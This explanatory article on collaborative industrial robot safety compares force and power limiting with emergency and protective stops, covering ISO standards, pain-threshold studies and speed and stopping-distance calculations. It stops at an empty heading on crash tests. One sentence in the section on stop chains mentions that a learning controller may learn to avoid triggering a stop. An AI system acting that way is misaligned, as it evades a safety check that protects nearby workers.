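# Limiting a robot's power and force instead of relying on an emergency stop

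## Two ways to keep a faulty robot from hurting someone

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools. Suppose an arm is packing boxes beside a worker when a fault sends it swinging towards her. She could escape injury because something stops the arm before it reaches her, such as a sensor that detects her or a colleague who presses the emergency stop button, or because the arm hits her too weakly to injure her. Engineers call the second approach power and force limiting. It allows contact between the robot and people but keeps the force, pressure and energy of that contact below set limits.

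An emergency stop has to work after the fault has already happened. Something must detect the danger, a signal must reach the motors, and the brakes must bring the arm to rest in whatever distance remains. An arm that is light, slow and weak needs none of this, because it is close to harmless both before and after the fault. But it is just as light, slow and weak during normal work, when it may need to lift something heavy, such as a gearbox.

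Safety engineers define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A stop mostly lowers the probability by keeping the arm from reaching the worker, while a force limit lowers the severity.

### The order of protective measures

The general standard for safe machine design is ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The edition in force is ISO (2010). The draft of its revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), requires designers to work through three steps in a fixed order.

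Designers start with inherently safe design, which means changing the machine itself to remove or reduce a hazard. If that isn't feasible or doesn't reduce the risk enough, they add safeguarding, which means fences and other guards, or protective devices such as a light curtain that halts the machine when somebody breaks the beam. That halt is a safety function, a control function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Designers address any remaining risk through information for users, which covers warnings, working procedures, training and protective equipment. ISO does not let them substitute a warning for the earlier steps.

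The measures come in this order because those built into the machine are likely to keep working, whereas experience has shown that well-designed safeguards can fail, that people defeat them, and that users may not follow instructions. ISO (2003) gave the same reason in almost the same words. The argument rests on engineering experience, and ISO gives no failure rates for it. The draft does explain that people have a motive to defeat a guard that gets in the way of their work or keeps breaking down, and ISO therefore asks for guards that interfere with the job as little as possible. A motor too small to crush a hand avoids this problem because its safety does not depend on a guard that people could bypass.

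Some of the draft's examples of inherently safe design involve only geometry. A designer can widen the gap between two moving parts until a hand fits in safely, or narrow it until no hand can enter. Other examples apply directly to robots. A designer can limit the force of a driven part until it is no longer a mechanical hazard, or reduce the kinetic energy of moving parts by limiting their mass or speed.

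Chemical engineers had a similar idea. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974, Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, argued that plants should hold smaller amounts of dangerous material instead of adding more equipment to contain it. His 1977 lecture on the subject was called "What you don't have, can't leak".

Power and force limiting does not fit neatly into the three steps. The ISO 12100 draft classifies limits on force, mass and speed as inherently safe design. But *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016), ISO's technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, lists "limiting forces" and "limiting speed" one step lower, alongside stopping.

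Both placements make sense because the limit can come from the hardware or from software. A light arm with small motors is physically limited in the force it can exert. A strong arm can be limited by software that monitors the load on its joints and holds the force down, but that limit is a safety function, and the arm is still strong enough to exceed it if the software or a sensor fails. Real arms often combine the two. The argument for putting inherently safe design first therefore supports a software limit only in part, and anyone who calls a robot "inherently safe" because it has force limiting should say which kind they mean.

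The 2016 specification also requires a stop as a fallback for force limits that run in the controller's software. After any detected failure in the safety-related parts of the control system, the robot must stop, and it may not restart until someone deliberately resets it with the operator outside the shared workspace.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the ISO safety standard for industrial robots, adds a separate class for arms that weigh no more than 10 kilograms, push with no more than 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag) and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that compares the old and new editions, reports that the standard accepts less reliable safety functions on these robots than on larger ones. This follows from the three steps, because a control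 failure matters less on a machine that can do less harm.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

An emergency stop is a stop that a person triggers with a single action to end a dangerous situation. The draft of ISO 12100 lists it among the "complementary" measures in the second step, together with devices for isolating energy and provisions for rescue. Designers can use these measures alongside the main ones, but not in place of them. An emergency stop alone might not protect the worker with the boxes, because she would have to notice the arm, understand that it was moving wrongly, find the button and press it in the time the arm took to cross the short distance to her shoulder.

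A protective stop relies on a safety function instead of a person to trigger it, for example when a laser scanner detects someone too close to the arm. Part 1 of the new robot standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers emergency stops, protective stops and normal stops (the ordinary end of a task) in separate clauses.

Machines can also stop in physically different ways, and the electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, sorts these into three categories:

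- In a category 0 stop the machine cuts power to its motors at once. Nothing depends on the controller any more, but the arm comes to rest wherever its brakes and its momentum leave it.
- In a category 1 stop the controller first brakes the arm in an orderly way, and the power goes off once the arm is still. The motion is more predictable, provided that the controller is working.
- In a category 2 stop the controller brakes the arm and the power stays on, so the robot holds its position actively and can resume quickly.

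An emergency stop has to end with the power off, which rules out category 2. Category 2 is better suited to protective stops in a busy shared workspace, because if the robot halts every time a worker reaches in for a part, a full restart each time would slow production a lot.

Some machines cannot be stopped quickly or safely, however well the stop button is designed. ISO warns designers not to rely on person-detecting sensors alone where a machine's stopping time is erratic or too long, or where it cannot stop partway through a cycle. Power loss can also be a hazard because a raised arm or a held load can fall, and the draft requires designers to restrain such parts or provide a safe way to lower them. A dynamically stable robot, which stays upright only while its motors balance it, falls when its power is cut. Engineers therefore have to build more than a switch to give a robot shutdownability,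 the ability to come to a safe halt whenever someone or something demands it.

In one case, ISO explicitly allows a limit to replace a stopping device. People who program or repair a robot traditionally hold an enabling device, a switch that allows motion only while they keep it pressed. Under the 2016 specification, a manufacturer may leave this switch off the handheld control if inherently safe design or safety-rated limits on force, speed or range reduce the risk as much as the switch would. If the robot relies on such limits, they must always stay active, at levels that are also low enough for programming, troubleshooting and maintenance. If a particular set-up turns them off, the robot needs the switch or some other protection.

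### From fences to shared workspaces

When the first robot deaths happened, protection meant keeping people and machines apart. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* describes two of them. On 25 January 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan had a problem, and Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. The still-active arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. The plant had a tag system for people who entered the robots' area, but nobody had taught it to him.

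In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, went to repair a robot behind a safety fence. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but he climbed over it and accidentally set the arm moving, and the arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to work the controls or that opening the fence would cut the power, so they could only watch until someone managed to switch the robot off.

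Hackaday is a magazine, not an accident investigator, so its account of Urada's death deserves some caution. If it is right, the death is a good example of the weakness that ISO describes. The plant had a working stop, but Urada bypassed it, and the bystanders who could have used it did not know how. A force limit would have needed no action from any of them, but it may not have been feasible, since a transfer vehicle that weighs a ton can crush a man even at low speed.

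Fences remained the normal answer, and they have a price of their own. A robot behind a fence cannot share a task with a person, and as ISO notes in the 2016 specification, this kept many operations that need human intervention from being automated at all. Collaborative robots, sold for work alongside people, came without the fence because their makers and installers moved the protection into the robot and the layout of the workspace. ISO names four methods for this, which an installer may combine:

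- Under monitored standstill (the "safety-rated monitored stop" of the older documents) the robot stands still with its power on while a person is in the shared space, and a safety function checks that it does not move.
- In hand guiding, a person moves the robot by hand through a control device, and the robot goes only where the person leads it.
- Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it never reaches a person while moving.
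- Power and force limiting lets a moving robot touch a person, and keeps the contact below the set limits.

Of these methods, only power and force limiting allows for a moving robot accidentally hitting someone. Monitored standstill and speed-and-separation monitoring are both refined forms of stopping, and they work only if their sensors and brakes work.

The standards took some time to catch up. Hartmann and colleagues trace ISO 10218 back to 2006, when it covered only the robot itself; a second part, on installing robots in a workplace, followed in 2011. The 2011 edition already defined "collaborative operation", and the specification of 2016 supplements its requirements on the subject, so Hartmann and colleagues slightly overstate the gap when they write that the 2011 edition did not address collaborative robotics. The specification added a detailed framework with limits on force, pressure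 and speed. ISO noted that it expected the values for power and force limiting to change in future editions.

In 2025 ISO moved most of the specification into Part 2 of the robot standard, ISO (2025), which turned guidance into requirements. It also dropped the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that only a whole application, with its tool, workpiece and task, can be judged safe for collaboration. The standard applies to workplaces where everyone present is a working adult. It does not cover consumer products or service robots in places open to the public, so a designer of a household robot can use its methods but cannot claim that the standard covers the robot.

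An installer can use recognised methods to stop the arm beside the packing table, limit its force, or do both. How much to rely on each method depends on its requirements and drawbacks. A stop works only if there is enough time and distance and every part in the chain responds. It also takes up floor space and interrupts work. A force limit requires a defensible figure for how hard a robot may hit a person, and a way to stay within that figure when a component fails. It also reduces the robot's speed and strength, and some robots have little of either to spare.

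## How much contact is harmless, and how fast a robot may then move

Many of ISO's limits on how hard a robot may touch a person come from a study at the University of Mainz in Germany, commissioned by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). Researchers slowly pressed a small probe against 100 healthy adults at 29 points, from the forehead to the calf, and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide for installers, prints the same table of limits as ISO's 2016 specification.

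The table gives two limits for each part of the body, a force in newtons and a peak pressure in newtons per square centimetre, and a contact has to stay within both. The pressure depends on how the force spreads over the skin. The face has the lowest force limit, at 65 newtons, with a pressure limit of 110 newtons per square centimetre. For hands and fingers, the force limit is 140 newtons, and the pressure limit is between 190 and 300 newtons per square centimetre, depending on the exact spot.

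These values apply to clamped contact, in which the body part is trapped, and which ISO includes under "quasi-static" contact. People tolerate more in transient contact, a brief impact in which the struck body part can recoil. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of the limits and the calculations behind them, put the dividing line at half a second. For transient contact the table doubles both limits, except on the skull, forehead and face, where they stay the same.

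Only the pressure limits in the table are pain thresholds measured in Mainz. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of injuries too slight for the lowest grade of the scale doctors use for accident injuries. According to DGUV, the factor of two comes from two older publications, which indicated factors of at least two and usually more.

Even those limits are less cautious than they sound, because DGUV took the third quartile of the Mainz results, the value that three quarters of the pain thresholds did not exceed. Most of the volunteers would already have felt some pain at the limit. "Harmless" here means that a contact may hurt a little but should not injure.

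### Why the limits rest on pain

Park, Han and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* why pain is used as the limit. Nobody has accurate data on the loads that cause mild injuries, and collecting it would raise ethical problems because the experiments would have to injure volunteers. Pain starts at a lower load than injury does, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone.

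Injury data from car accidents are a poor guide to harmless contact. Zanella and colleagues point out that they come mainly from dead bodies, crash dummies and accident reconstructions, which can be used to determine when a skull breaks but provide little information about when a living person bruises. Many of these data are also in units of energy, which alone does not determine how much a contact hurts. A needle can injure someone at an energy that would be harmless from a foam ball.

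Some direct evidence supports the claim that pain comes before injury. Park and colleagues pressed a probe against 90 Korean men at 15 points until they reported pain, and a dermatologist then examined 4,050 photographs of the skin. The most common marks were dents and redness. Four photographs showed scratches, and no mark lasted until the next day. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by the same group in which the first injuries took about three times as much force as slight pain. It adds that the relation between pain and injury is still not fully understood.

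That margin applies to healthy volunteers. Lucas and colleagues excluded, for example, people with clotting disorders, who may well bruise sooner. Someone with reduced sensation could be injured before feeling anything.

Studies also use the term "pain threshold" for different levels of pain. Park and colleagues told their volunteers to stop at four or five on a ten-point scale, which they explained as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. Lucas and colleagues told theirs to stop at one.

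According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a web page on the origin of the limits, the criterion can be either the start of pain or the start of injury, meaning swelling or a small bruise, depending on the collision risk in a particular workplace. A worker who might bump into the arm once a year can put up with more than one who touches it every hour, so the distinction is reasonable, but a single table of limits cannot include it.

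### What later measurements found

*Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) reports the most thorough check, a set of three studies with 112 volunteers run by the Fraunhofer IFF research institute in Magdeburg with doctors from the local university. For clamping, the researchers used the same instrument as the Mainz team. For impacts, they strapped the body part in place and swung a weighted pendulum into it, a little faster each time, until the person said stop. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense up before the blow.

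The table compares ISO's force limits with the forces at which pain began in the Magdeburg tests. The measured values are again third quartiles, for a blunt, padded contact surface. Where a region had several test points, the table shows the range.

| Body region | Clamped, ISO limit (N) | Clamped, measured (N) | Transient, ISO limit (N) | Transient, measured (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 70–100 | 130 | 80–130 |
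| Face | 65 | 50 | 65 | 70 |
| Chest | 140 | 60–90 | 280 | 110–120 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 80 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 130–190 | 280 | 250–480 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 150 | 260 | 270–280 |

ISO's limits are suitable for the hands and lower legs, but those for the trunk are far too high to prevent pain. A blow to the abdomen began to hurt at little more than a third of the force that ISO allows. Part of the problem is that ISO doubles the clamping limit to set the impact limit. The ratio of the impact threshold to the clamping threshold ranged from 1.1 to 2.8, and it was below two at 15 of the 26 points where ISO applies this factor.

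This doesn't prove that a robot within ISO's limits would injure anyone, because the force limits come from injury data. If the threefold margin between pain and injury also holds on the trunk, which is uncertain, injury to the abdomen would begin at around 240 newtons, barely above ISO's limit of 220. Injury to the shoulder would begin at around 330 newtons, below the 420 that ISO allows there.

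The pressure limits have less support. Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz test on 11 people and found much lower pressure thresholds at most points, such as 70 newtons per square centimetre on the palm instead of 260. Yet the forces at which pain began were similar in both laboratories, which suggests that the difference comes from how the teams measured or analysed pressure rather than from the volunteers. Behrens and Pliske do not believe that the Mainz values are people's actual pain thresholds, and they recommend replacing them.

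The Korean results support the same conclusion, which matters because eleven people alone would be a weak basis for overruling a hundred. The third quartiles of Park and colleagues are below the Mainz limits at 14 of 15 points, in some cases by a lot (94 against 250 newtons per square centimetre on the thigh), though mostly above the Magdeburg ones. Their machine advanced at one millimetre per second, so the comparison with slow pressure is fair, even though their paper has "collisions" in its title.

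Han and colleagues' *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022) adds an upper bound. In 40 men, the average force at which pain began ranged from 24 to 107 newtons across 29 body parts. The most they could bear was much higher, from 90 to 430 newtons. Han, Park and colleagues later measured force thresholds in actual impacts for *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), a joint paper with Behrens.

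According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO carried the 2016 limits unchanged into the 2025 edition. DGUV has passed the newer results to the standards committees for the next revision. Until then, a robot that fully complies with the standard can still hurt most of the people it bumps in the stomach.

### Who was not measured

All of these studies tested adults, mostly healthy ones of working age. Behrens and Pliske excluded everyone past working age, and their doctors screened out people whose health might put them at risk. Park and colleagues tested only men between 20 and 50 and excluded anyone with a pacemaker or an artificial joint. The other Korean study of 2022 and the one by Lucas and colleagues also had only male volunteers. None of the studies has data on children or frail people.

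The gaps matter because sensitivity varies between groups. Lucas and colleagues cite research in which older people had lower pain thresholds, and younger women tended to have lower thresholds than men of the same age. But in Park's study, the men under 30 were more sensitive than those over 30 at every point, by up to a third.

*Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values* reports clinical tests on pain-free older adults, one of the groups that robot researchers left out. The clinical researchers pressed a one-square-centimetre probe against the participants and, for safety, never went beyond 1,000 kilopascals. That equals 100 newtons per square centimetre, less than the lowest pressure limit in ISO's table. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the clinical one is an average over the probe and ISO's is a peak. Still, it would be odd to let a household robot press harder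 on an older person than a clinician would.

The Magdeburg doctors ruled out testing the neck muscle, even on healthy adults, because nerves that control vital functions run close to it, and a volunteer might have lost consciousness and fallen. Behrens and Pliske instead estimated its force limits from those of the jaw muscle. DGUV tells installers that the eyes and larynx must never be a point of contact.

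### From a force limit to a speed limit

A controller can keep an arm below a chosen speed, but the force of an accidental collision also depends on what the arm hits. Installers therefore need to convert the force limit into a speed limit. ISO does this with a simple model, in which the robot is one mass, the body part is another, and the soft tissue between them is a spring. The model uses five quantities:

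- v is the robot's speed relative to the person at first touch.
- m_R is the effective mass of the robot, the mass it presents at the point and in the direction of contact. This is usually less than the mass of the whole arm, because the joints let parts of the arm stay behind.
- m_H is the effective mass of the body part, defined in the same way.
- k is the stiffness of the tissue, the force needed to compress it by a given distance.
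- F is the force limit for that body part.

Suppose the robot touches a person who is standing still. It compresses her tissue, which slows the robot and pushes the body part away. After a moment both move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so this speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H).

At that instant the tissue stops compressing, so the force is at its highest. The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is

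½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. In the model all the missing energy sits in the compressed tissue. A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F² / 2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

v = F / √(k μ)

Only the peak load matters here, because the limits are maximum values. The tissue has taken its worst load by the time the arm and the body part are moving at the same speed, so it makes no difference whether the arm then bounces off or stays in contact. ISO's derivation assumes that the arm and the body part stay together and that deforming the tissue uses up all the lost energy. Real collisions are rarely like that, but Zanella and colleagues show that the formula does not need this assumption.

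If the body part is trapped, it cannot move away, and it behaves like an infinitely large mass. The reduced mass μ then becomes m_R, and the limit falls to

v = F / √(k m_R).

When a body part is clamped, all of the robot's kinetic energy has to go into the tissue, whereas in free contact some of it remains as movement. The difference grows with the robot's mass. For very heavy robots, the speed limit for free contact levels off while the limit for clamped contact keeps falling, which will matter for humanoids.

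The model treats tissue as a perfect spring and the collision as motion along a straight line, and it ignores the motors, which may keep pushing after the impact. Where a hand could be trapped, the robot therefore needs a limit on its lasting force as well as on its approach speed. Zanella and colleagues also note that current standards contain little about prolonged contact, such as when a person and a robot carry something together. Repeated loading could then strain muscles and joints even if no single force is too high.

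### A worked example: a robot arm and a face

Zanella and colleagues apply the formula to the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, without a gripper or a load. Its effective mass under ISO's rule is 5.545 kilograms. The force limit for the face is 65 newtons. The stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre, or 75,000 newtons per metre, which is the value DGUV gives for the spring that should represent a face in a test device.

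The remaining input is the effective mass of the head. Working backwards from the speed limit that Zanella and colleagues publish gives about 4.4 kilograms. With that value the reduced mass is

μ = (5.545 × 4.4) / (5.545 + 4.4) = 2.45 kg,

and the limit for free contact is

v = 65 / √(75,000 × 2.45) = 0.15 m/s.

If the head is trapped, for example against a wall, the limit is

v = 65 / √(75,000 × 5.545) = 0.10 m/s.

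Both results match the published ones. The first match only confirms the arithmetic, because the head mass came from the published result. The second checks the other three inputs, because it doesn't depend on the head mass.

At 0.10 metres per second, the arm carries less than 0.03 joules of energy and would compress the face by just under a millimetre before stopping. If the head is free to move, the arm may carry more than twice as much energy, because over half of it remains as movement of the head and the arm.

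Small changes to the inputs noticeably change these speed limits. Adding three kilograms of gripper and load would lower the clamped limit to 0.08 metres per second, and so would using the 50-newton clamping threshold that Behrens and Pliske measured on the face. Using their 70-newton impact threshold would raise the free limit slightly, to 0.16 metres per second.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

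Zanella and colleagues have two objections to how ISO applies this model. One is that for clamped contact, ISO lowers the force limit but keeps the formula for a body part that can move away. They think this may understate the risk, and they recommend using the formula for clamped contact whenever a person could be trapped.

How much trapping a body part changes the safe speed depends on the part's effective mass. ISO gives the thigh an effective mass of 75 kilograms, the mass of a whole person, because a standing person cannot easily pull a leg back. This is so much heavier than the robot arm that trapping the thigh changes the speed limit by only about four percent. The forearm's effective mass is 2 kilograms, and with the same Franka arm, ISO's formula allows almost twice the speed that the clamped formula does. At that speed, the peak force on a trapped forearm would reach almost twice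 the limit. For a trapped hand, Zanella and colleagues' figures imply about three times the limit.

DGUV's guide partly answers this objection. It allows a brief peak at the start of a clamping contact if the peak stays within the transient limit, which for most of the body is twice the clamped limit. The peak on the forearm would just about pass, but the peak on the hand would not. A trapped face would also fail, because its peak would be about one and a half times its limit, and that limit is not doubled for brief contact. The objection still holds for hands, which matter most because people put them in a robot's way more often than any other part of the body.

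The other objection concerns the robot's effective mass, which ISO sets at half the total mass of the moving parts, plus the load. This is easy to calculate, but the true value changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. It is low when a bent arm can fold at the elbow and much higher when a straight arm pushes along its own length. The rule can therefore overstate the mass, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be, or understate it, which makes the speed limit too high to be safe.

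For the Franka arm, ISO's rule was mostly conservative. Zanella and colleagues calculated the arm's true effective mass across its workspace, in 20 directions at each position. The rule's speed limits were 56 to 90 percent of the average limits based on those masses, depending on the body part. The rule could still be unsafe in individual postures, which an average would not show, and the calculation covered only one orientation of the hand.

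### Contact area and sharp edges

So far the calculation has used only the force limit, which is enough for a blunt surface. With an edge or a corner, contact can reach the pressure limit first. If the pressure is even, the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, or the force limit if that is lower.

For the face, that point comes at about 0.6 square centimetres. If the edge of a metal part touches the cheek over 0.3 square centimetres, the permitted force drops from 65 to 33 newtons. Speed is proportional to force in the formula, so the free limit for the Franka arm also halves, to about 0.08 metres per second. A real edge would be worse, because the pressure is highest along the edge.

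Zanella and colleagues also conclude that doubling the contact area from one to two square centimetres doubles the permitted speed. This is true only while the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. According to DGUV's table, an evenly loaded contact on any part of the body reaches the force limit before its area reaches 1.5 square centimetres, and enlarging the area beyond that point does not raise the permitted speed. DGUV says the force limit is still necessary because a padded robot can hit someone with hardly any pressure on the skin and still overload the deeper tissue or knock the person over.

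Padding and rounded edges are still worth having, because the edges of tools and workpieces usually make pressure the deciding factor when a hand is trapped. If slowing the robot down is not enough, DGUV recommends larger surfaces, padding or elastic grippers. It considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of shared work.

The relation between area and pain may also be less simple than the rule implies. Lucas and colleagues tested square metal probes with sides of 7, 14 and 24 millimetres at six points on the arms and hands of 11 men. At every point, the middle probe needed the most force to cause pain, although the rule implies that the largest should have. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 newtons with the small probe, 64 with the middle one and 32 with the large one.

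Nobody has explained this yet, and 11 men are too few to settle it. But researchers in this field normally use the middle probe, including in studies that set limits. If the result holds up, those limits may be too high for surfaces of other sizes.

ISO is also drafting a report on contact with moving machinery in general. The draft sets 0.8 square centimetres as the smallest contact area to evaluate and covers the body only up to the shoulders. Limiting contact force does not make every tool safe. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016) reports a talk by Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots, who said that a force-limited robot may not handle an unguarded knife next to people, because a knife needs a guard however weak the arm is.

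### What caution costs in speed

An installer often cannot know which part of the body a robot will hit, or whether that part will be trapped. The safe assumption is that the robot will always hit a trapped face, which limits the Franka arm to 0.10 metres per second everywhere. Zanella and colleagues compared this fixed limit with an ideal system that can determine the body part, the direction of contact and the arm's true effective mass, and can rule out clamping. That system could let the arm approach an abdomen at an average of 1.7 metres per second. For most of the body, the fixed limit makes the robot more than ten times slower than the ideal system would.

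This probably overestimates what better sensing could gain. The abdomen figure uses ISO's transient limit of 220 newtons, but in Magdeburg pain began at 80 newtons. At that force the speed drops to about 0.6 metres per second, still six times the fixed limit. The robot would also have to recognise body parts reliably enough for someone's safety to depend on it. Zanella and colleagues say that most factories have no such system, partly because the technology isn't mature enough and partly because smaller firms prefer something simpler and cheaper.

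Installers can recover some of the speed without a camera that recognises faces by keeping the robot away from people's heads. DGUV already asks them to do this through the layout of the workspace and safety-rated limits on the robot's range, and to make sure that only hands and arms can get trapped. DGUV's table gives hands and faces the same stiffness, but the force limit is 140 newtons for a hand and 65 for a face. For the same robot arm and a blunt surface, the speed limit when a body part is clamped therefore rises from 0.10 metres per second for a face to 0.22 for a hand.

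## Checking whether a stop could arrive in time

An arm limited to 0.10 metres per second in case it hits a face is too slow for much factory work. A stop lets the arm run faster while nobody is near, provided the stop arrives in time. To check this, an installer adds up the delays from the moment something goes wrong until the arm is at rest, and compares the total with the time the arm would take to cause harm.

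### The links in the chain

*A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) divides an automatic stop into three delays: detecting the worker, activating the stop, and braking. A full check has to include two more links, because someone or something must decide that a stop is necessary, and the robot must end up in a safe state. Each link fails differently:

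- Something has to notice the danger. A light curtain reacts to anything that breaks its beam, but a camera can lose sight of a hand behind the arm or a box. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, tracked a worker with a depth camera and warn that blind spots can lead to a wrong distance. Their software also reported body parts that weren't there, so they discarded every detection with a confidence below 0.6. If the sensor misses a person, the robot keeps moving when someone is close. If it sees a person who isn't there, the robot stops for no visible reason.
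- Someone or something has to decide. Industrial robots commonly follow a fixed rule and stop at every collision they detect. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), the robot instead estimated the force and carried on after a light contact, which cut the time for a task by up to 70 percent. But a robot that underestimates the force will keep pushing. A controller that learns from experience may also come to anticipate a stop and behave in ways that avoid triggering it.
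- A signal has to reach the motors. A broken wire or a frozen computer can block it, and nobody may notice until they need the stop. ISO's rule that the robot must stop after any detected failure helps only with failures that the system can detect.
- The brakes have to absorb the arm's energy. A heavier load or worn brakes lengthen the stop, and the arm comes to rest further along than the installer calculated. Only a measurement on the real robot will show this.
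- The robot has to end in a safe state. An arm that locks its brakes against a trapped hand can go on pressing, and a robot that has to balance will fall if the stop cuts its power.

The name on a stop button is a poor guide to how the arm will brake. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, compared the stops of three robots with the standard categories and found that they did not match exactly. On the UR10e, a common collaborative arm, the emergency stop is a category 1 stop that keeps the arm on its planned path. A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, happens only when the robot detects a fault or exceeds a limit, and an external device cannot trigger it.

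### Stopping before contact

Speed and separation monitoring depends on what ISO calls the protective separation distance, S_p, the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before it reaches a person. It is the sum of six terms:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person moves towards the robot before it has stopped.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
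- S_s is how far the robot moves while it brakes.
- C is how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the possible error in the robot's position.

Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second, the standard assumption when nobody measures her speed. The arm moves towards her at 1.0 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds. The first three terms are

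S_h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m,

S_r = 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m,

S_s = ½ × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2 m.

The arm therefore has to begin stopping when she is 1.1 metres away, plus whatever the other three terms add. Most of this distance comes from her movement, so reducing the stopping time matters more than shortening the robot's path. At half the speed and with equally hard braking, the arm would brake in 0.2 seconds, and the total would fall to about 0.6 metres. About 60 percent of that reduction comes from giving her less time to walk.

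Figures for real robots are similar. The KUKA arm that Svarny and colleagues used in 2019 took 0.43 seconds to brake from 1 metre per second, which gave a separation distance of 1.17 metres. If the sensor measures only the person's distance from the robot's base, the installer must add the arm's reach of 0.8 metres, so the robot has to stop whenever someone comes within about two metres of the base. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 metres for a small UR3 arm moving at 0.5 metres per second, using the 0.4-second stopping time from the manual.

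The result is only as accurate as the braking figures. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a result of just 0.236 metres for a UR10e at 5 metres per second, before allowances for reach and for error in the person's position. It assumes that the arm stops within 0.1 seconds and 0.05 metres. But an arm that brakes evenly from that speed in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 metres, so the two assumptions are inconsistent.

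The robot's own safety settings give a far less optimistic estimate. According to Svarny and colleagues (2022), the setting that permits 5 metres per second allows a stopping time of one second and a stopping distance of two metres. With those values, the formula gives 3.6 metres. A stricter setting limits the speed to 0.75 metres per second and requires a stop within 0.3 seconds and 0.3 metres, which reduces the result to about 0.8 metres.

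Better sensing can reduce the distance. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that continuously calculate every position the person and the robot could reach. These systems let the robot keep working with someone only about 0.2 metres away, but they need uninterrupted measurements of the position of the person's body. In 2019 Svarny and colleagues noted that depth cameras did not yet have the safety rating for this.

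Their own solution combined a stop with a force limit. The arm slowed to 0.42 metres per second when any tracked part of the upper body came within 1.33 metres of its moving parts, and it stopped only if the head came within 0.60 metres. This arrangement finished the task fastest of the five they tried. A collision might still hurt. At 0.42 metres per second, the spring model from the previous section gives a peak force on the chest of about 200 newtons, which ISO allows, but pain began at 110 to 120 newtons in the Magdeburg tests.

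All these distances assume an automatic sensor. If a person has to trigger the stop, the installer must add human reaction time, which is roughly 0.2 seconds even for someone who expects the signal and has a finger on the button. With that delay, the arm in the example would travel half a metre between the signal and standstill. A worker caught by surprise needs much longer to react. ISO's 2016 specification therefore makes a button optional. The worker must be able either to stop the robot with a single action or to leave the shared space without obstruction.

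### Stopping after contact

If the arm touches someone before it has stopped, the stop can still reduce the peak force if it takes effect before the peak arrives. The spring model shows how much time that leaves. Two masses with a spring between them oscillate, and the spring goes from first touch to full compression in a quarter of a cycle. This takes

t = (π/2) √(μ/k),

where μ is the reduced mass and k the stiffness of the tissue. For the Franka arm and the face in the previous section, μ is 2.45 kilograms and k is 75,000 newtons per metre, so

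t = 1.57 × √(2.45 / 75,000) = 0.009 s.

The force peaks after nine milliseconds. If the head is trapped, μ rises to 5.545 kilograms and the peak comes after about 14 milliseconds. For masses of 3 kilograms and 1 kilogram and a very soft spring of 5 newtons per metre, the formula gives 0.61 seconds to full compression, close to the 0.6 seconds in a simulation by Zanella and colleagues.

The formula doesn't include the robot's speed. A slower arm hits less hard, but the force peaks just as soon, so slowing down doesn't give the stop more time to act. Softer tissue or padding delays the peak, and reducing the stiffness to a quarter doubles the time available.

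The force on a face peaks nine milliseconds after contact, much sooner than a real arm can stop. The KUKA arm in the 2019 experiment took about 100 milliseconds to react to a stop command. Even if it had started braking at the instant of contact, it would have slowed by only about 0.02 metres per second before the force peaked. Pressing a stop button would take a person more than twenty times as long as the force takes to peak, and the arm's reaction time would add to that.

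### The crash tests at the German Aerospace Center

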